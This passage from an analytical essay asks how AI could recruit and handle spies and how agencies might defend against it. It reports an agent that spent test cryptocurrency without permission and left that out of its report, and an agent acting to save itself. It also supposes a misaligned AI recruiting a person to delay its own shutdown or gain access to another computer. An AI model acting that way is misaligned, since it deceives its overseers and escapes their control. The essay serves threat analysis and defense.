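SCSP contradicts itself about trust. It imagines an AI making small talk for months "until trust is established," but also says that winning enough trust to make someone betray their country is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform." It supports the second claim by quoting Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who said some relationships would stay "uniquely, stubbornly human."

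SCSP leaves out what Moore said just before that. In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, he accepted that digital tools might one day predict human behavior better than people can, but he thought people would still confide in each other out of a sense of common humanity. Moore had his own reasons to stress this, since recruiting people is his service's main business and he invited Russians to work with it in the same speech.

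By contrast, former CIA officer Peter Warmka suggests in SPYSCAPE's *Peter Warmka & the Brave New World of AI* that avatars could build relationships online and potentially recruit people without any human contact.

The disagreement is partly about whether a source needs a human handler or only needs to believe he has one. Jonathan Toebbe grew fond of an undercover officer he knew almost nothing true about, and people in the romance-baiting experiment trusted an AI more than the human operators. Korbein Schultz seems to have needed little beyond payment and encouragement. The bond Moore describes probably matters more to someone who risks execution for years. SCSP itself expects such a person to feel betrayed, and probably stop cooperating, if they learn that their handler was a machine.

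In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) gives a reason to think that recruitment by message will get harder. He is a former CIA case officer and a researcher at RAND, a policy institute. He accepts that AI already rivals human persuaders in limited settings, but points out that every message mixes evidence with persuasion, and the reader can't see how much of each it contains. As AI gets better at persuasion, a sensible reader should give less weight to messages and more to what people tell him in person. In an interview with Defense One (2026), Mulligan described a more modest role for AI, helping human officers word their messages.

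This argument describes how people ought to react, but many won't. Jinchao Wei, for example, spied for his contact even though he distrusted him from the first week.

### The parts of the job

The table sets a case in which each part of the job mattered beside what the two kinds of AI handler could supply.

| Part of the job | A case where it mattered | A state using an AI | An AI acting for itself |
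|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Tai Shen Kuo met James Fondren on a holiday visit | Public profiles and the state's own files | Public profiles |
| Noticing a crisis | Gregg Bergersen worried about money after government | Online posts, conversations, bought or stolen records | Online posts and conversations |
| Sustained attention | Robert Hanssen hated his handlers' silence | Messages, with officers for meetings | Messages, until someone shuts it down |
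| Making steps acceptable | Bergersen thought he was helping Taiwan | A cover story with real companies behind it | A cover story with little behind it |
| Paying | Schultz received about $42,000 | The state's budget | Money it earned, stole or misused |
| Offering protection | Nathan Laatsch wanted citizenship | Refuge, a passport, help for relatives | Advice and promises |
| Giving tasks | Lin Hong chose the subjects of Fondren's papers | Questions from analysts | Whatever serves its own goals |

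**Finding people.** Kuo was useful to Lin largely because he already knew people with clearances. An AI can replace some of those contacts by searching professional networking sites, though it will miss people who don't advertise their access. Lisenbee's *Covert Connections* describes fake job offers to American defense staff on these sites as a low-risk, low-cost tactic. Volunteers are easier to find because they come to the handler. Mulligan suggests that American stations abroad let an AI deal with volunteers first, since most are useless or dangerous and officers expose themselves by meeting them.

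**Noticing a crisis.** Handlers usually learned about money worries or resentment from the person or a mutual friend. SCSP thinks an AI could infer them from signs of frustration or withdrawal online. The recruiter would then face the same false alarms as an investigator, but has much less to lose. A wrong guess wastes a few messages unless the person reports them, whereas an investigator who guesses wrong may damage an innocent person's career.

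**Sustained attention** is the part of a handler's work that an AI could do best. It can answer at three in the morning, and it doesn't have to hand the source over to a new officer after a few years. Such a handover upset one of Marc Polymeropoulos's sources. An AI can't share a meal or sit in a car with someone, as Kuo did with Bergersen, although Wei's and Schultz's handlers didn't need to.

**Making each step seem acceptable.** The cases suggest that describing the work believably mattered at least as much as moving in small steps. An AI could write such descriptions and keep their details consistent. It would also have to judge when to ask for something improper, and the fraud syndicates still had senior staff handle the equivalent moment.

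**Paying.** Many sources earned little or nothing, so an AI handler wouldn't need much money. SCSP suggests that AI could adjust each payment to what the source produces. The Office of Strategic Services warned in 1944 that paying for results tempts sources to invent reports, and Mulligan thinks AI now makes inventing them much easier. A state could end up paying hundreds of sources whom nobody has met for reports fabricated with AI. Bryce Pedicini was already selling papers that he said came from Google and Wikipedia.

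**Offering protection.** Moore described a woman codenamed ECCLESIASTIC, who worked for MI6 against German intelligence in 1944. MI6 officers helped look after her in retirement until she died, just after turning 100. An AI could offer safety advice and reassurance, but not that kind of care. Reassurance alone can still be effective, since a source usually can't test a promise of protection until he needs it. Victor Cherkashin's promise to keep Aldrich Ames safe apparently worked.

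**Giving tasks.** An AI could turn a list of intelligence needs into questions that suit a particular source's job and quickly compare the answers with other reports. It could also assign physical errands. RentAHuman, an online marketplace, advertises that AI agents can hire people to inspect a shop or collect a package. The site claims to have more than 787,000 profiles and to hold payments in escrow. These errands resemble the first ones that Iranian handlers gave to young Israelis. But the people on the site are looking for ordinary paid work, and their willingness to photograph a storefront is little evidence that anyone would photograph a secret document.

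### A state with AI, and an AI on its own

States have begun using AI for the writing part of a handler's work. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes a small network of ChatGPT accounts, mostly active during mainland Chinese business hours, that wrote and translated messages supposedly from staff at three organizations interested in geopolitics. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the operation also produced what looked like marketing material offering "social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources." In February 2026, OpenAI reported that other accounts, probably also in China, had drafted emails inviting state officials and policy analysts in the US to paid consultations, according to Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

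These cases show operators using a chatbot as a translator and copywriter. They don't show that the chatbot held the conversations or that anyone agreed to help. FDD's *New Report Shows How China Uses AI* (2025) concluded that such tools can make recruitment faster, larger in scale and "possibly" more successful.

An AI acting for itself would start with much less money. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email from an AI agent. According to the email, the agent had $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Its instructions forbade it to use its operator's identity or to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. A misaligned AI might ignore such rules. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and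 left the spending out of its report. *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) covers an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry that involved borrowed identities. These incidents fall far short of paying a source $42,000, but an AI that could steal or earn money online might eventually be able to pay that much.

A handler can fake which country they work for more easily than they can fake money, as the invented Taiwanese general in Fondren's case shows. But Toebbe was wary enough to want a signal at a real government building, which an AI without human help would struggle to arrange. A few people might also knowingly help an AI because they felt sorry for it or shared its stated aims.

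Time could be a bigger obstacle. Lin and Kuo waited about ten years for Fondren's first proven disclosure, and developers may replace an AI system long before then. A misaligned AI might not need a source for that long, since one favor at the right moment could delay its shutdown or get it access to another computer. In the simulation where Claude approached the junior researcher Jenny, it was looking for a single favor of that kind.

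### An assistant the person already trusts

Most failed approaches end at the first message, but an AI assistant or companion that someone uses every day doesn't have to send one. The user may already have told it about a divorce, debts or a missed promotion, so it might know about a crisis months before any employer or credit agency does. Friends and relatives brought in 30 of the 87 recruits in Herbig's counts, which suggests how useful existing trust can be.

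The assistant also wouldn't need a false name. The user would know it was an AI and would be mistaken only about whose interests it served. It could serve someone else's interests because a foreign state controlled the company or had tampered with the system, or because the AI was misaligned. People with clearances learn to be careful about foreign contacts, but few would think of an app they had used for two years as one.

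This might not work easily. Users might lose their attachment to an assistant that asked them to commit a crime, and a familiar assistant that suddenly started asking about classified work might alarm them more than a stranger who did the same. The attempt would also leave records. If the AI ran on a company's computers and the company wanted to look, it could search its logs for similar conversations with other users, so one person's complaint could expose the whole effort.

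### Four hundred sources and 400,000 warnings

Volume can make up for a low success rate. According to Raw Story, a book by two former Defense Intelligence Agency officials claims that China sends as many as 30,000 LinkedIn messages an hour to recruit spies, and that one success can justify the whole effort. That rate is hard to reconcile with MI5's count of more than 20,000 people approached in Britain, which China would pass within an hour. The book's figure may include every automated message, however vague.

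If an AI approached all of the roughly four million Americans with clearances and one in 10,000 agreed to spy, the state behind it would gain 400 sources, nearly twice the number of offenders since 1947 in Herbig's database. But if one in ten reported the approach, the authorities would also receive 400,000 reports.

| Invented example | People approached | Share who agree | Share who report it | Sources | Warnings |
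|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 400 | 400,000 |
| Everyone, with an innocent opening | 4,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 4,000 |
| A chosen group | 4,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 40 | 400 |

These rates are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. The share of people who agreed would depend on how well the AI chose them, how much it offered and how long it waited before asking. The share who reported the approach would depend on how suspicious the first message looked and how easy it was to report. In June 2026 the security services of the Five Eyes, an alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning about Chinese recruitment through job sites. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's service, NZSIS, says that such an approach often starts with a request on a harmless topic. Someone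 who is offered work writing about shipping, for example, has nothing obvious to report.

The warnings would also affect the number of sources. If thousands of people reported similar messages in the first week, investigators could find the accounts behind them, alert everyone else and perhaps identify those who had replied. The reports would be harder to connect if the AI wrote differently to each person and used separate accounts. Even so, approaching everyone looks like a poor strategy for a state that wants its sources to last. In the table, approaching the chosen group produces one source for every ten warnings, compared with one for every thousand from approaching everyone.

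The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that the warning mentioned thousands of job adverts. Semafor's *Intelligence alliance warns of China's spy recruiting efforts* links the warning to concern that Beijing is using AI to flood recruitment sites. China called the accusations "entirely fabricated."

### From secrets to acts

A handler would need much more than one persuaded officer to launch a nuclear missile. An American land-based launch requires a valid order from the president, codes that the crew don't have beforehand, two officers acting together and normally the agreement of a second crew elsewhere. If one officer in 10,000 would agree to help, and their decisions were independent, both members of a crew would agree in only one pair in 100 million. Such decisions aren't always independent, because one recruit can persuade a friend,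 as happened in John Walker's ring, but even two willing officers couldn't produce the order.

Besides giving away secrets, as Christopher Cooke did, a single officer in a similar job could neglect a duty, pass on a false report at a tense moment or tell the handler which colleagues were unhappy. Outside nuclear forces, one person can sometimes be enough. SCSP notes that an insider may be the only way into a computer network with no internet connection.

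The person being used may not understand what he is doing. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes "scam attacks," in which callers or correspondents use money problems, appeals to patriotism and threats of criminal charges to manipulate people into harming their own country. The only confirmed use has been against Russia, very probably by, or with help from, people working for Ukraine's government. The article predicts that AI will make the tactic cheaper and available to more groups. This tactic worries me more than slow recruitment to sabotage, because it doesn't require the victim to decide to betray his country.

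### Defenses and what they cost

Easy reporting would help against both human and AI handlers. If reporting Wei's contact had been as quick as deleting it, his friend might have suggested reporting it instead. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, lists signs to look for from the Five Eyes warning, including a move to a supposedly more secure platform and payment in cryptocurrency. But if 400,000 reports took an hour each to check, 200 investigators would need a year. Many of the reports would also be about legitimate recruiters and innocent friends.

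Reporting also has to be safe for people who have already hidden something, as Benjamin Bishop had. Agencies could let people correct an omission about a contact without automatically losing their clearance, although some who had lied deliberately would escape punishment. This would be a much smaller concession than Charney's proposal to give spies a safe way to confess.

Helping people in crisis might stop a recruitment before there is anything to report. A sympathetic stranger has less to offer someone whose employer already helps with debts, a divorce or a lost promotion. Even if only one clearance holder in twenty had serious trouble in a given year, that would be 200,000 people. Most of those helped would never have spied, so an agency should judge the help mainly as support for its staff.

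Confidentiality is the harder problem. If counselors report everything to the security office, people with problems will stay away and may talk to a chatbot instead, but if counselors keep everything private, investigators will sometimes miss a real warning. Since so few people in trouble turn to espionage, privacy seems the better choice unless someone describes an actual recruitment approach or a crime.

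NZSIS advises clearance holders not to advertise their clearances online. Following this advice would make holders harder for an AI to find, but many contractors depend on their clearances to get work and want employers to see them. Agencies could also ask staff to report AI companions as they report foreign partners. I think this would be a mistake for ordinary use, because it would embarrass many people and teach some of them to hide the relationship, as Bishop hid his. Asking staff to report any AI that asks about classified work or offers money for it would be more reasonable.

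AI companies can look for recruitment attempts on their own systems, as OpenAI did. This means examining private conversations, and it can't detect attempts by a state that runs its own model. Requiring two people for a dangerous action works whether the handler is a person or a machine, but it roughly doubles the staff needed. Agencies can do this for launch keys and a few other critical systems, but not for every document an analyst opens.
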